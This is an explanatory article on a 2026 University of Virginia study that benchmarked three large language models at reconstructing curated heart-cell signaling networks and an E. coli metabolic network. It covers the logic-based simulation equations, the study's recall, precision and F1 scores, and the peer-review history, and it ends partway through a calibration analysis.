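# The 2026 UVA Health study of large language models as builders of cell network models

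## What did the UVA study ask, and what did it report?

In 2026, researchers at the University of Virginia (UVA) published a test of whether large language models (LLMs) can write out the reactions inside a cell accurately enough to simulate the cell. LLMs are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in response to a prompt; GPT, Gemini and Claude are examples. In *Benchmarking biochemical networks generated by large language models*, Tewari, Dahl and colleagues gave one LLM from each of these three families a list of genes and asked which of the listed molecules act on which others. They compared the answers with curated networks, which people had assembled from published experiments. They then turned the answers into simulations and checked the simulations against laboratory results.

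The team tested the LLMs against four curated networks. Three describe signaling in the heart: the growth of heart-muscle cells, the activation of fibroblasts (cells that produce connective tissue), and the response of heart-muscle cells to stretch. The fourth covers the core metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli*, which turns food into energy and building material. The LLMs reproduced 24–65% of the reactions in the signaling networks, depending on the LLM and the network, and 64–91% of those in the bacterial one. Simulations built from the LLMs' signaling reactions matched only 6–33% of published experiments, while the curated networks match 77–95% of the same experiments.

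Jeffrey Saucerman led the study in UVA's Department of Biomedical Engineering. Jeevan Tewari and Benjamin Dahl share first authorship, and Adam Bates and Jason Papin are the other authors. Saucerman also co-wrote the papers that introduced the three heart networks, so the laboratory that ran the test also produced the answer keys for signaling. The National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, funded the study through several grants, and the UVA Cancer Center provided a pilot grant.

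### How a cell passes on a signal

A cell responds to its surroundings through chains of molecules, each of which changes the activity of the next. One such chain starts when nerve endings in the heart release the hormone noradrenaline. The hormone binds to the beta-adrenergic receptor on the surface of a heart-muscle cell. The receptor switches on an enzyme that makes cyclic AMP, a small messenger molecule that spreads inside the cell. Cyclic AMP activates protein kinase A, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other proteins, changing what they do. One of its targets is CREB, a protein that binds to DNA and makes particular genes more or less active.

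Dhalla, Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Vasoactive Hormone-Induced Signal Transduction in Cardiac Hypertrophy and Heart Failure*, review how the hormone acts through cyclic AMP and protein kinase A to make heart cells produce more protein and grow. At first this growth, called hypertrophy, helps the heart cope with a heavier load, but it can become harmful if the stimulus persists. Hypertrophy usually precedes heart failure, which affects about 26 million people worldwide.

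The chain also overlaps with others more than this account suggests. Noradrenaline also acts on the alpha-adrenergic receptor, which works through other messenger molecules. Dhalla and colleagues cite evidence that both routes involve the enzymes ERK1 and ERK2. A drug that blocks one route may therefore leave the other to drive growth, and the combined effect is hard to work out by following one chain at a time.

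### What a network model is for

Biologists combine the chains into a network model. Its nodes are proteins, genes, small molecules or properties of the whole cell, such as cell size. In a signaling network, a reaction is a link with a direction and a sign, meaning that one node activates or inhibits another. In a metabolic network, a reaction is a chemical conversion, so its description has to include which substances go in, which come out, in what proportions, and whether the conversion can run backwards.

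*Predictive model identifies key network regulators of cardiomyocyte mechano-signaling* (Tan, Buchholz and colleagues, 2017) describes the stretch network in the UVA study. The network connects 94 nodes with 125 reactions, from nine sensors of mechanical force to ten gene products and cell properties. Such a network shows which nodes act on which others. To find out how the whole cell responds, researchers add equations that compute each node's activity from the nodes acting on it.

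They can then simulate a perturbation, which is a deliberate change to a cell, such as adding a hormone or disabling a gene. *Logic-based modeling of biological networks with Netflux* (Clark, Chowkwale and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial from Saucerman's laboratory, gives an example with five genes that guide early heart development. In the model, the gene NKX2-5 suppresses the gene ISL1 and promotes two others, TBX1 and PITX2. When Clark and colleagues disable NKX2-5 in the simulation, ISL1 stays high, while TBX1 and PITX2 rise later than usual. In the laboratory experiment they used for comparison, lower NKX2-5 led to more ISL1 and less TBX1 and PITX2. The simulation matches the experiment for ISL1, but it matches for the other two genes only if a delay counts as a reduction, which is how Clark and colleagues interpret it.

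Predictions of this kind matter because a drug is a perturbation, and laboratories cannot test every perturbation. Switching off the 94 nodes of the stretch network two at a time would take 4,371 experiments, but a computer can simulate them all to identify the few worth testing in cells. A model can also help explain how an existing treatment works. Clark and colleagues give the example of Entresto, a combination drug for heart failure. Simulations of the stretch network showed how the drug's effects on separate pathways reinforce each other.

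That explanation came after doctors already had the drug. A harder test is to predict a result before doing the experiment. Watkins and Saucerman (2026) did this with a model of heart-cell growth in *Mapping a genome-scale in vivo knockout screen to a mechanistic network model*. They started from 939 genes whose loss gives mice an abnormally shaped heart, and connected 37 of them to the model. They then simulated turning down each gene and found five whose effects agreed with the mouse data. The model predicted that three of these five promote growth. When the researchers silenced each of the three in heart cells from newborn rats, the cells grew less in response to a growth-triggering drug.

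### Why hand over the work to an LLM?

All of this depends on having a good network, and building one by hand takes a great deal of reading. Tan and colleagues drew the reactions of the stretch network from 172 papers and set aside another 55 so that they could test the finished model on experiments not used to build it. For another heart-cell network, described in *Context-independent essential regulatory interactions for apoptosis and hypertrophy*, researchers summarized 5,463 experimental results from 134 papers by hand. For each result they recorded the experimental conditions, the input, the molecule measured, the effect and the time it took. The finished network had 59 components.

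Reading the papers also requires judgment. Two papers may report different effects because they used different cells, and some links are missing from the literature. Metabolic networks need their own curation because every conversion must have the correct proportions and connect properly to the others.

LLMs looked promising because they had already done well at tasks that require broad knowledge of published work. Tewari and colleagues point to high scores on the US Medical Licensing Examination, law exams and Advanced Placement exams, and to the success of other kinds of AI in predicting protein structures and cell types. If an LLM could recall the links between a hundred molecules as readily as it answers exam questions, it could save a biologist months of reading. But the reactions in a network have to work together, whereas a wrong answer on an exam usually doesn't affect the others.

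Barney (2026) writes in *Test of Large Language Models Reveals Promise, Pitfalls for Biomedical Research*, UVA Health's announcement of the study, that scientists in universities and companies already use LLMs for biology but have less often rigorously tested the quality of the predictions. Tewari and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had built predictive biochemical networks with LLMs and measured the networks' quality.

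### Right reactions, right behavior

For each signaling network, the researchers gave the LLM the subject, such as "cardiac hypertrophy", and the list of genes and other nodes from the curated version. The LLM worked through the list twenty nodes at a time. For each node, it had to give direct interactions with other nodes on the list, including the source, the target, and whether the source stimulates or inhibits the target. The researchers asked for interactions supported by the literature but included no papers in the prompt.

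The three LLMs were GPT-5.2 Pro from OpenAI, Gemini 3.0 Pro-Preview from Google and Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic. Each built every signaling network ten times, because an LLM can give different answers to the same prompt, and this produced 90 networks. For *E. coli*, the researchers used a similar prompt but asked for complete chemical conversions. The LLMs did not have to work out which genes belong in the network, so in that respect their task was easier than that of a biologist who starts from nothing.

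Tewari and colleagues then asked whether the LLM had listed the right reactions. The 24–65% and 64–91% figures are recall, the share of the curated network's reactions that the LLM also listed. Extra reactions don't lower recall, so an LLM could raise its score by listing more reactions, even if some were wrong.

They also asked whether a simulation built from those reactions behaves like a real cell. For signaling, they measured perturbation accuracy, the share of published perturbation experiments whose outcome the simulation reproduces. For *E. coli*, they asked whether the simulated bacterium could grow on various foods, and the results varied widely.

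A network can have high recall and still give wrong predictions when simulated. Suppose an LLM lists four of the five links in the noradrenaline chain (hormone to receptor, receptor to cyclic AMP, cyclic AMP to protein kinase A, and protein kinase A to CREB) but omits the link from CREB to a gene. Its recall for the chain is 80%. If no other route leads to that gene, though, the simulated hormone has no effect on it, and the simulation mispredicts every experiment that measures this effect.

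### From preprint to final version

Tewari, Dahl and Saucerman (2025) posted the first version of the study, *Benchmarking of signaling networks generated by large language models*, as a preprint on 29 July 2025. It tested older LLMs on only the three signaling networks. The journal eLife published that text with reviews on 22 January 2026. The revision of 13 July 2026 added newer LLMs, counts of the extra reactions the LLMs had listed, and the *E. coli* network. Tewari and colleagues added the bacterial network after a reviewer objected that three signaling networks were too narrow a test, and they changed "signaling" in the title to "biochemical" to match. The final version followed on 31 July 2026, and UVA Health announced the findings on 16 September.

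eLife's verdict improved along the way. The journal no longer accepts or rejects papers after review. Instead its editors and reviewers publish an assessment of each paper, with terms from two fixed scales that eLife defines. The scale for significance runs from "useful" through "valuable", "important" and "fundamental" to "landmark". The scale for evidence runs from "inadequate" through "incomplete", "solid", "convincing" and "compelling" to "exceptional".

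The January assessment of *Benchmarking of signaling networks* rated the findings "valuable", meaning that they matter within a subfield, and the support "solid", which allows for minor weaknesses. It also included a request for a wider range of networks and measures. In July, after the authors had supplied both, each rating rose one step. The findings became "important", meaning that they have implications beyond a single subfield, and the support became "convincing", meaning that the methods are appropriate, validated and in line with the current state of the art.

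At eLife, ratings for evidence improve more often than ratings for significance. Adamson, in *The eLife Model*, compared the first and final versions of 2,051 articles and found that the evidence rating had risen for 43.8% of them and the significance rating for 20.3%. Among articles first rated "valuable", 29.1% moved up.

The upgrade also rests on fewer opinions than the first assessment did, because the reviewing editor, Martin Graña of the Institut Pasteur de Montevideo, assessed the revision without going back to the two original reviewers. One of them had called the evaluation inadequate. The new ratings, including "convincing", apply to the benchmark as a piece of research, not to the networks that the LLMs produced. The assessment is confusing on this point because its opening sentence describes a method that uses LLMs to benchmark the curated models, whereas Tewari and colleagues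 used the curated models to benchmark the LLMs.

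## How do the human-made networks predict what a cell will do?

Saucerman and several groups of co-authors published the three signaling networks between 2012 and 2017. Each consists of a list of reactions and a set of equations for simulating them.

The largest network covers the growth of heart-muscle cells. Ryall and colleagues published it in 2012, and Khalilimeybodi, Paap and colleagues revised it in 2020 in *Context-specific network modeling identifies new crosstalk in β-adrenergic cardiac hypertrophy*. The network connects 106 nodes with 191 reactions from 14 well-established growth pathways. Signals enter through 17 inputs and end at genes and cell size.

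The second network describes how fibroblasts become myofibroblasts, the active form that lays down scar tissue. *A computational model of cardiac fibroblast signaling predicts context-dependent drivers of myofibroblast differentiation* (Zeigler, Richardson and colleagues, 2016) combines ten pathways into 91 nodes and 134 reactions. *Systems pharmacology model to control cardiac fibrosis* (Saucerman, 2019) reports that a slightly smaller version is based on 177 papers, with at least two citations for every reaction. A model is useful here because doctors want more scar tissue in some places and less in others. *Fibroblast mechanotransduction network predicts targets for mechano-adaptive infarct therapies* (Rogers, Richardson and Flegg, 2022) explains that scar tissue keeps the heart wall from rupturing after a heart attack, but too much of it in healthy muscle can lead to heart failure.

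The third is the stretch network. All three networks contain the route through the proteins Ras, Raf and ERK, so they aren't fully separate tests.

### How Tan and colleagues chose the reactions

To curate the stretch network, for example, Tan and colleagues began with papers reporting that a protein plays some role when heart muscle is stretched or pumps against high pressure. They then looked for other papers confirming that pairs of these proteins interact directly, and accepted evidence from experiments unrelated to stretch.

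Tan and colleagues required stronger evidence for the molecules that sense stretch. Each needed at least three separate studies in which researchers had either stretched the sensor by itself or put it into a type of cell that had not responded to stretch before. Five sensors met this standard. The team also included four proteins that respond to stretch in an unknown or disputed way. One of these, the sodium–hydrogen exchanger, moves sodium into the cell and acid out. Studies disagree on whether its role in stretch depends on two hormone receptors, only one of them, or neither. The answer key therefore includes some judgment calls on unsettled questions.

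Tan and colleagues reserved for testing every paper in which researchers had stretched rat heart-muscle cells in a dish. Those papers recorded how a whole cell responded, while the papers used to build the network mostly supplied single links, such as "this protein activates that one". The test therefore checks whether links from many separate experiments, when combined, correctly predict how a cell behaves.

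### From a list of reactions to equations

The laboratory runs the networks with its own program, Netflux. The user enters the nodes and reactions in a spreadsheet, as Clark and colleagues show in their tutorial, and the program writes and solves the equations. Kraeutler, Soltis and Saucerman worked out the mathematics in *Modeling cardiac β-adrenergic signaling with normalized-Hill differential equations* (2010).

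Every node has an activity between 0 (off) and 1 (the maximum). For a protein that works only when it carries a phosphate group, an activity of 0.3 means that 30% of its copies carry one. Suppose a node with activity $X$ activates another with activity $Y$. Then $Y$ changes over time according to

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = \frac{1}{\tau}\left(W\, f(X)\, Y_{max} - Y\right)$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

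- $dY/dt$ is the speed at which $Y$ changes.
- $\tau$, the time constant, sets how slowly the node responds.
- $W$, the weight, is the strength of the reaction, from 0 to 1.
- $Y_{max}$ is the highest activity the node can reach. It is normally 1, and setting it to 0 disables the node.
- $f(X)$ converts the activity of the upstream node into a push on the downstream one.

The activity stops changing when the two terms in the brackets are equal, so $Y$ settles at $W f(X) Y_{max}$.

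The function $f$ is a Hill function, an S-shaped curve that biologists use for responses that rise and then level off. Kraeutler and colleagues rescaled it to fit activities between 0 and 1:

$$f(X) = \frac{B X^n}{K^n + X^n}, \qquad B = \frac{EC_{50}^{\,n} - 1}{2\,EC_{50}^{\,n} - 1}, \qquad K = (B-1)^{1/n}$$

Here $n$ sets the steepness of the curve, and $EC_{50}$ is the upstream activity that produces half the full effect. $B$ and $K$ are calculated from those two numbers so that no input gives no effect, full input gives full effect, and an input of $EC_{50}$ gives exactly 0.5. With the default values of $n = 1.4$ and $EC_{50} = 0.5$, $B$ is about 2.565 and $K$ is about 1.377.

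With the default $EC_{50}$ of 0.5, a half-active node makes the next one half-active too (if $W$ is 1). Another value would make the signal weaken or grow at every step of a long chain. Kraeutler and colleagues found that their results depended heavily on the value of $EC_{50}$ and hardly at all on $n$.

Many nodes have more than one input, and Netflux combines inputs with three rules:

- **NOT**, for an inhibitor: $1 - f(X)$
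- **AND**, when the node needs both inputs: $f(X_1)\,f(X_2)$
- **OR**, when either input is enough: $f(X_1) + f(X_2) - f(X_1)\,f(X_2)$

Kraeutler and colleagues demonstrate all three with a toy network of five nodes. Node C becomes active if A or E is active. E becomes active if C is active and D is not, and B activates D. When they briefly turn on A in the simulation, C and E become active and stay active after A is off, because each keeps the other active. Turning on B switches both off. A reader could easily miss this kind of memory in a list of reactions.

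The curators have to pick the rule for each node. Tan and colleagues used AND for the gene that makes the hormone BNP, for instance, because several DNA-binding proteins are each necessary to switch it on. They based these choices mainly on known biochemistry but sometimes inferred the rule by comparing experiments.

### Why the equations need no measured rates

A conventional biochemical model needs numbers for how quickly each enzyme works and how much of each protein the cell contains, but biologists have measured few of these for most pathways. The logic-based equations avoid them by tracking activity as a fraction of its maximum and giving nearly every reaction the same default settings. Differences between nodes then come from which nodes act on which others, whether they activate or inhibit them, and which logical rule applies.

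Kraeutler and colleagues tested how well such a simplified model could match a detailed one. They chose the noradrenaline pathway, which already had a biochemical model with 88 parameters, and built a logic-based version with 25 nodes and 36 reactions, leaving all the settings at their defaults. In both models they weakened one node at a time and calculated the effect on the others. The sizes of the effects correlated at 0.75. When they sorted the effects into activating, inhibiting and neutral, 457 of 484 (94%) agreed, and only three were activating in one model and inhibiting in the other.

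The timing matched less well. With default settings, the logic-based version produced fading oscillations that were not prominent in the biochemical model, and Kraeutler and colleagues had to adjust 11 parameters to make the curves agree. The method is therefore better at predicting whether a node's activity goes up or down than when or by how much. The test also compared two models with each other, so it cannot show that either matches a real cell.

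### A chain of three nodes

In an example chain, a hormone activates an enzyme, which activates a gene. The example uses the settings Tan and colleagues chose for the stretch network, an input of 0.7 and a weight of 0.9 for each reaction.

| | Enzyme | Gene |
|---|---|---|
| No hormone | 0 | 0 |
| Hormone at 0.7 | 0.9 × f(0.7) = 0.9 × 0.717 = 0.645 | 0.9 × f(0.645) = 0.9 × 0.659 = 0.593 |
| Hormone at 0.7, enzyme at half strength ($Y_{max}$ = 0.5) | 0.323 | 0.9 × f(0.323) = 0.268 |
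| Hormone at 0.7, enzyme disabled ($Y_{max}$ = 0) | 0 | 0 |

The simulation predicts that the hormone raises the gene's activity from 0 to 0.593, and that disabling the enzyme while the hormone is present brings it back to 0.

With a second enzyme that also responds to the hormone and acts on the gene in the same way, the gene's activity depends on how the two enzymes combine. If either enzyme is enough (OR), the activity is 0.593 + 0.593 − 0.593 × 0.593, or about 0.83, and disabling one enzyme lowers it only to 0.593. If the gene needs both (AND), the activity is 0.9 × 0.659 × 0.659, or about 0.39, and disabling either enzyme switches the gene off. Two networks with the same links can therefore predict different effects for the same drug.

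Tan and colleagues measured how much the choice between AND and OR matters by changing every AND in the stretch network to OR. The share of test experiments that the simulation matched fell from 78% to 51%. Even when they lowered the weights to compensate, the share never rose above 70%.

### Scoring a prediction

Published experiments usually report that a protein's activity rose, fell or did not change significantly, rather than giving it on a scale from 0 to 1, so the researchers reduce each simulation to the same three outcomes. For a stimulus such as stretch, they compare the node's activity with its level before the stimulus. For a drug that blocks a node, they compare the stimulated cell with and without the drug. A prediction counts as correct if the simulated outcome matches the published one. Random guessing among the three would be right a third of the time on average.

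A simulation almost always produces at least a tiny change, so the researchers also need a threshold below which they count a result as "no change". Tan and colleagues used 5%, though they describe this as a relative change in one place and an absolute change in another. A fall from 0.593 to 0.56 would count as a change under the relative definition (5.6%) but not under the absolute one (0.033). In their later study of the growth network, Khalilimeybodi and colleagues used 1% because many of the simulated effects were small.

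Tewari and colleagues give these accuracies for the curated networks, which they ran with the settings from the original publications:

| Network | Nodes | Reactions | Test experiments | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-cell growth | 106 | 191 | 114 | 94.74% |
| Fibroblast activation | 91 | 134 | 83 | 81.93% |
| Response to stretch | 94 | 125 | 171 | 77.33% |

The last figure corresponds to 133 of 172 experiments, but Tan and colleagues originally reported 134. The difference is too small to affect any comparison with the LLMs.

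Much of the gap between the growth network and the stretch network may come from the choice of test questions. The stretch network matched all 52 experiments in which researchers applied only stretch, and 82 of the 120 (68%) in which they also blocked a node. According to Khalilimeybodi and colleagues, the growth network's original test contained no blocking experiments, so its 94.74% score covers only the easier kind of question.

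Khalilimeybodi and colleagues then gave the growth network a harder test, with 450 experimental results of several kinds. With its original settings, the network still matched more than 80% of the results in which researchers had only added a stimulus. It matched about 60% of those in which they had made a cell produce extra copies of a protein, and 24% of those in which they had blocked a protein, which is worse than random guessing.

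The OR rule is one possible explanation. The original growth network gave every reaction a weight of 1. If two routes to a gene are both fully active, the rule gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Blocking one route still leaves 1, so the simulation shows no change. Khalilimeybodi and colleagues cite this insensitivity, along with missing reactions and the unrealistic assumption that all reactions are equally strong. When they re-estimated four of the shared default settings, the score for blocking experiments rose to 63% and the total score reached 77%. However, they chose the new settings to match these same experiments, so the improved scores don't measure how well the network predicts unseen data.

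### Can such a model be made to fit anything?

One of the two reviewers of the UVA study rejected this way of testing, calling it meaningless to apply differential equations to such complex networks because the values of their many parameters can drastically change the results. The reviewer repeated a well-known joke that four parameters are enough to fit an elephant and a fifth will make it wiggle its trunk, and attributed it to the physicist Richard Feynman.

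The worry has some basis because the stretch network has 657 adjustable numbers, three for each reaction and three for each node, and only 172 test results to check it against. Someone who tuned each number separately could probably match most of those results even with a badly wrong network.

Tewari and colleagues answered that they had not fitted the equations to data, and that the earlier studies had checked the models against experiments not used to build them. They also listed Nobel Prizes for work with differential equations, on subjects from nerve impulses to climate, and traced the joke to John von Neumann. The prizes have little bearing on whether these three models are sound. It is more relevant that such models are routine in the field. *Guidelines for mechanistic modeling and analysis in cardiovascular research* (Colebank, Oomen and colleagues, 2024) names kinetic and logic-based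 models as the two most common kinds for cell signaling.

The claim that nobody fitted the equations is well supported for the growth and stretch networks. Ryall and colleagues took their settings from the earlier noradrenaline model. Tan and colleagues chose the input of 0.7 and the weight of 0.9 themselves, but they did so to keep as many nodes as possible between 50% and 95% active, so that a change in either direction would show. When they varied the settings at random, by up to 20% for $Y_{max}$ and 30% for the others, the stretch network still matched more than 70% of the experiments. This is the strongest evidence against the reviewer's claim that parameter values drive the results, at least within that range.

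The AND and OR rules are a weaker part of the model. They are also choices, and they have a large effect on accuracy, so the predictions depend on them as well as on the wiring. The curators inferred some of the rules from experiments, but Tan and colleagues kept the test papers out of the construction of the network, so this does not mean they fitted the rules to the test.

Other work on such models has been less strict about the separation. Rogers and colleagues extended the fibroblast network to 109 nodes and matched about 81% of the experiments in their test set. They had picked the default values of $n$ and $EC_{50}$ by trying a range and keeping those that gave the best accuracy. The reviewer's objection applies to that step, although two shared numbers allow far less fitting than hundreds of separate ones.

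The reply does not address another problem, which is that the people who built the networks also designed the test. Saucerman's laboratory decided which papers to hold back, which results to count and how to record each one. A researcher who knows a field well enough to build the network probably also knows the findings in the test papers, even without citing them. Tan and colleagues published their list of test results with references, so others can check how each result was recorded, but no outsider chose which results to include.

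Several predictions were tested in later experiments, which are more convincing because the results could have gone against the model. *The Microenvironment of the Pathogenesis of Cardiac Hypertrophy*, a review, reports that simulations of the growth network pointed to Ras as the hub through which many signals pass, and that new experiments blocking Ras and three proteins in related pathways supported this. Khalilimeybodi and colleagues used their revised model to predict two unknown links between calcium signaling and the noradrenaline pathway, then found support for both in heart cells from newborn rats. Watkins and Saucerman did the same for three genes. But Saucerman's laboratory was involved in all of this work, which tested only a handful of the thousands of predictions the models can make.

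These doubts matter less for the comparison with LLMs than the reviewer suggested. Tewari and colleagues ran the curated and the LLM-generated networks through the same kind of equations and scored them on the same experiments, so a flaw in the equations would not by itself explain why the curated networks did so much better. A bias in the choice of test experiments could favor the curated networks, since the same laboratory built those networks and chose the experiments, but it would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

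A high score is also weak evidence for many of the individual reactions. Khalilimeybodi and colleagues deleted 174 reactions from the growth network one at a time and rescored it on 75 experiments with isoproterenol, a drug that acts on the same receptor as noradrenaline. Only 40 of the deletions changed the accuracy. Parallel routes often carried the signal anyway, and some reactions lie on pathways that the drug hardly uses. These experiments neither support nor contradict the other 134 reactions, so the case for including them in the answer key rests on the papers the curators read.

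## How much of the known signaling networks did the LLMs reproduce?

Tewari and colleagues used the same script with every LLM and worked through each gene list in batches of 20. The 106 nodes of the heart-cell growth network took six rounds. Each follow-up message began with "That looks great!", whatever the LLM had answered, so the messages gave no hint about mistakes.

The LLM had to give at least one interaction but fewer than a maximum, which the researchers set at the largest number of connections in the curated network. Both limits can affect the score, because the minimum pushes an LLM to offer a link even when it has little basis for one, and the maximum reveals a small fact about the curated network. The standard of evidence was also a little unclear, because the researchers asked for interactions "supported by available literature" in one sentence and for "plausible" ones in the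 next.

The LLMs answered in JSON, a text format that programs can read easily. A fixed format prevents some errors unrelated to biology. In *Welcome to Robert's Bytes*, Amanfu describes a rerun of the 2025 version of the test in which the main failure came from a mismatch between the format of the answers and the program that extracted the links. Amanfu earned a PhD in Saucerman's laboratory, so the rerun isn't fully independent.

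The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to 1.0 and limited the output to 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They say they "optimized" the prompt but don't explain how. If they compared different wordings on these same three networks, the scores may be a little higher than they would be with the same prompt on a new network.

The study's methods included no literature search by the LLMs, so their answers presumably came from training. The LLMs also gave no references for their links. In earlier work, the team asked older LLMs for the PubMed numbers of supporting papers, but the numbers were rarely accurate. A biologist using one of the LLM-generated networks would therefore have to look for the evidence behind each link.

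### Recall in the three networks

The LLMs' recall varied widely within each network:

| Network | Lowest recall | Highest recall | Matching number of links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-cell growth | 37.70% | 63.87% | 72 to 122 of 191 |
| Fibroblast activation | 24.07% | 60.49% | 39 to 98 of 162 |
| Response to stretch | 29.07% | 64.53% | 50 to 111 of 172 |

Tewari and colleagues give the percentages, and the last column shows the whole numbers that fit them. Averages over ten runs would rarely be whole numbers, so the two ends of each range probably come from single runs. The totals of 162 and 172 are larger than the 134 and 125 reactions in the published networks, probably because a reaction with an AND rule has several inputs, and the researchers count each input as a separate link when they compare the network with an LLM's answer.

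The highest scores for the three networks are within about four percentage points of each other, while the lowest and highest scores for each network differ by 26 to 36 points. The choice of LLM, or luck in a particular run, therefore affected the score more than the choice of network. Tewari and colleagues also report p-values below 10⁻⁹, but the tests compare the LLMs with the curated network, whose recall is 100% by definition, so they confirm only that the LLMs' networks were incomplete.

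In the growth network, all three LLMs did well on the first steps of a signal, such as the link from the growth factor EGF to its receptor. They also reproduced several well-known chains:

- the noradrenaline route from the beta-adrenergic receptor through cyclic AMP to CREB
- the route from the enzyme phospholipase C through the messenger diacylglycerol to protein kinase C
- the PI3K–Akt–mTOR pathway, which controls growth and protein production in many kinds of cell
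- the route from calcium through calmodulin and the enzyme calcineurin to NFAT, a protein that binds to DNA

The LLMs did worse near the end of the network, where signals reach transcription factors (proteins that bind to DNA and control genes), then the genes themselves, and finally cell size. The genes they covered poorly include those for the calcium pump SERCA, two forms of the muscle protein myosin, and the hormones ANP and BNP. They reproduced the well-known activation of the transcription factor NFAT by calcineurin, but were less reliable on the regulation of transcription factors in general, including NFAT.

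The fibroblast network showed a similar pattern. The LLMs consistently found the cyclic AMP pathway, the Ras–Raf–ERK route, and the links between hormones and their receptors. They were inconsistent on signaling through the receptor for the hormone angiotensin II, on the route from the growth-factor receptor PDGFR to the enzyme Abl, and on gene regulation. They also had trouble with the links between collagen, the main protein of scar tissue, and the enzymes that break it down. These gaps would matter to anyone using the network to study scarring.

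For the stretch network, the LLMs reproduced the shared machinery for calcium and protein production but missed parts of the first stage, where mechanical force acts on the sensors. *Predictive model identifies key network regulators of cardiomyocyte mechano-signaling* includes nine sensors, among them integrins, which anchor a cell to its surroundings, and a calcium channel.

Tewari and colleagues suggest that the LLMs missed the later steps because these depend more on cell type. In their reply to the reviewers, they add that the curators relied on experiments in particular kinds of cell, while LLMs presumably draw on the whole published literature. They attribute the gaps at the start of the stretch network to biologists having studied stretch-dependent proteins less.

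The explanation about cell types is plausible, but the team didn't test it, for example by naming the cell type in the prompt to see whether recall improved. The prompts described the growth network as "cardiac hypertrophy" but the other two only as "fibroblast" and "mechanosignaling", without mentioning the heart. An LLM could therefore give links that are correct for skin fibroblasts or stretched bone cells and get no credit for them. But this omission can't explain everything, because the LLMs also missed gene regulation in the growth network, where the prompt did mention the heart.

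One reviewer asked whether the LLMs were biased towards activation or inhibition. In the curated growth network, 13.61% of the links are inhibitions, compared with 10.69% of GPT's links, 9.46% of Gemini's and 8.31% of Claude's. Tewari and colleagues consider the bias minimal and say that its direction isn't the same across the three networks. These shares don't measure how often an LLM gave a link the wrong sign, because mistaking one inhibition for an activation and one activation for an inhibition would leave the share unchanged.

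Combining answers from repeated runs or several LLMs fills some of the gaps. For the growth network, the researchers pooled every link that any LLM listed in any of its ten runs. The pooled list included 158 of the 191 curated links (83%), compared with 122 in the best single run. But it also included every mistake from all 30 runs.

### What a database lookup achieves

Recall of 24–65% is hard to judge without knowing how well other shortcuts work. A biologist could also look up links in a protein-interaction database, which collects interactions from published research. Van de Graaf, Eggertsen and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking of protein interaction databases for integration with manually reconstructed signalling*, tested five such databases on the same three heart networks. Saucerman was a co-author of this study too. The database Pathway Commons recovered the most:

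| Network | Pathway Commons | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Heart-cell growth | 71% (137 of 193) | 37.70–63.87% |
| Fibroblast activation | 69% (98 of 142) | 24.07–60.49% |
| Response to stretch | 68% (85 of 125) | 29.07–64.53% |

The best LLM runs had recall 3 to 9 points below that of the best database, and the worst were 33 to 45 points below. The two studies counted the networks' reactions differently, which may explain the smaller gaps but not the larger ones. On recall alone, a biologist who already has the gene list would have gained nothing by asking one of these LLMs once instead of using the database.

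Van de Graaf and colleagues found that the databases recovered central pathways shared by many cells but did poorly on gene regulation and on links specific to one tissue. The LLMs had much the same weaknesses, so their gaps are less likely to come only from some peculiarity of LLMs. General collections of biological knowledge may contain less about these links, or the curators may have included links that few other people would have chosen.

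However, recall doesn't show which source gives a network with fewer interactions that don't belong. A large database will recover many of the right interactions partly because of its size, and a biologist would still have to remove the rest. The same is true of an LLM that gives long answers.

### Precision and the extra links

In the first version of the study, the team reported only recall. A reviewer objected that researchers could be misled if an LLM produced far more wrong links than right ones. Tewari and colleagues then added precision, which is the share of an LLM's links that are in the curated network, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

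$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a curated network has 10 links among 10 nodes, and three LLMs try to reproduce it. The first lists a few links, the second lists more, and the third lists all 100 possible links, including those from a node to itself.

| | Short list | Longer list | Every possible link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links listed | 5 | 12 | 100 |
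| Of these, in the curated network | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Recall | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Precision | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| F1 | 53% | 55% | 18% |

The third LLM has perfect recall, but its answer is useless because its precision is only 10%. An ordinary average of the two would be a respectable-looking 55%, but F1 is low whenever either one is low. The first two LLMs have nearly the same F1 even though they made quite different errors. A biologist might prefer the short list as a reliable starting point, or the longer one if they plan to check every link anyway.

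Gemini generally had much higher precision than Claude or GPT, but the F1 scores of all three were fairly close. When two LLMs have the same F1, the one with higher precision must have lower recall. Gemini's higher precision therefore came largely from leaving out more links, including correct ones.

Claude and GPT produced networks with more links than the curated ones. The curated growth network has 191 links, and each model matched at most 122 of them. At least 36% of the links in each model's growth network were therefore absent from the curated one, and this minimum rises with the number of links the model produced.

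### Why accuracy is the wrong measure

Accuracy usually means the share of all decisions that are correct. Here the LLM in effect decides whether each possible link exists. Each of the growth network's 106 nodes could act on any of the 106, including itself, so there are 106 × 106 = 11,236 possible links. The curated network contains only 191 of them (1.7%).

An LLM that listed no links would be right about the 11,045 absent links and score 98.3% for accuracy. Tewari and colleagues included such an empty network, which they called the "null predictor", in their comparison to show this problem with accuracy. Its recall is zero, but its specificity, the share of absent links correctly left out, is perfect.

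Accuracy can even rank a useful answer below an empty one. The LLMs typically listed a few hundred links each. Suppose one lists 300, of which 120 are in the curated network. The other 180 count as errors, as do the 71 real links it missed. That makes 251 errors in 11,236 decisions, an accuracy of 97.8%, while an empty list would score 98.3%. The answer's recall of 63%, precision of 40% and F1 of 49% describe it much better.

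The LLMs did far better than chance. Picking 300 of the 11,236 possible links at random would find about five of the real ones, while the weakest LLM run for the growth network found 72. The LLMs reproduced a good deal of published biology, although much of it is textbook material that a biologist could find quickly.

### Does repetition make a link more trustworthy?

A biologist who can't check every link might want to start with those that the LLM gives most consistently. One reviewer asked for a test of whether the LLMs' confidence could serve as a guide. The team measured an LLM's confidence in a link as the share of ten runs in which the link appeared, then compared this confidence with the curated network in a calibration analysis. If an LLM is well calibrated, about 70% of the links that appear in seven of the ten runs should be correct, as should nearly all of those that appear in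 every run.

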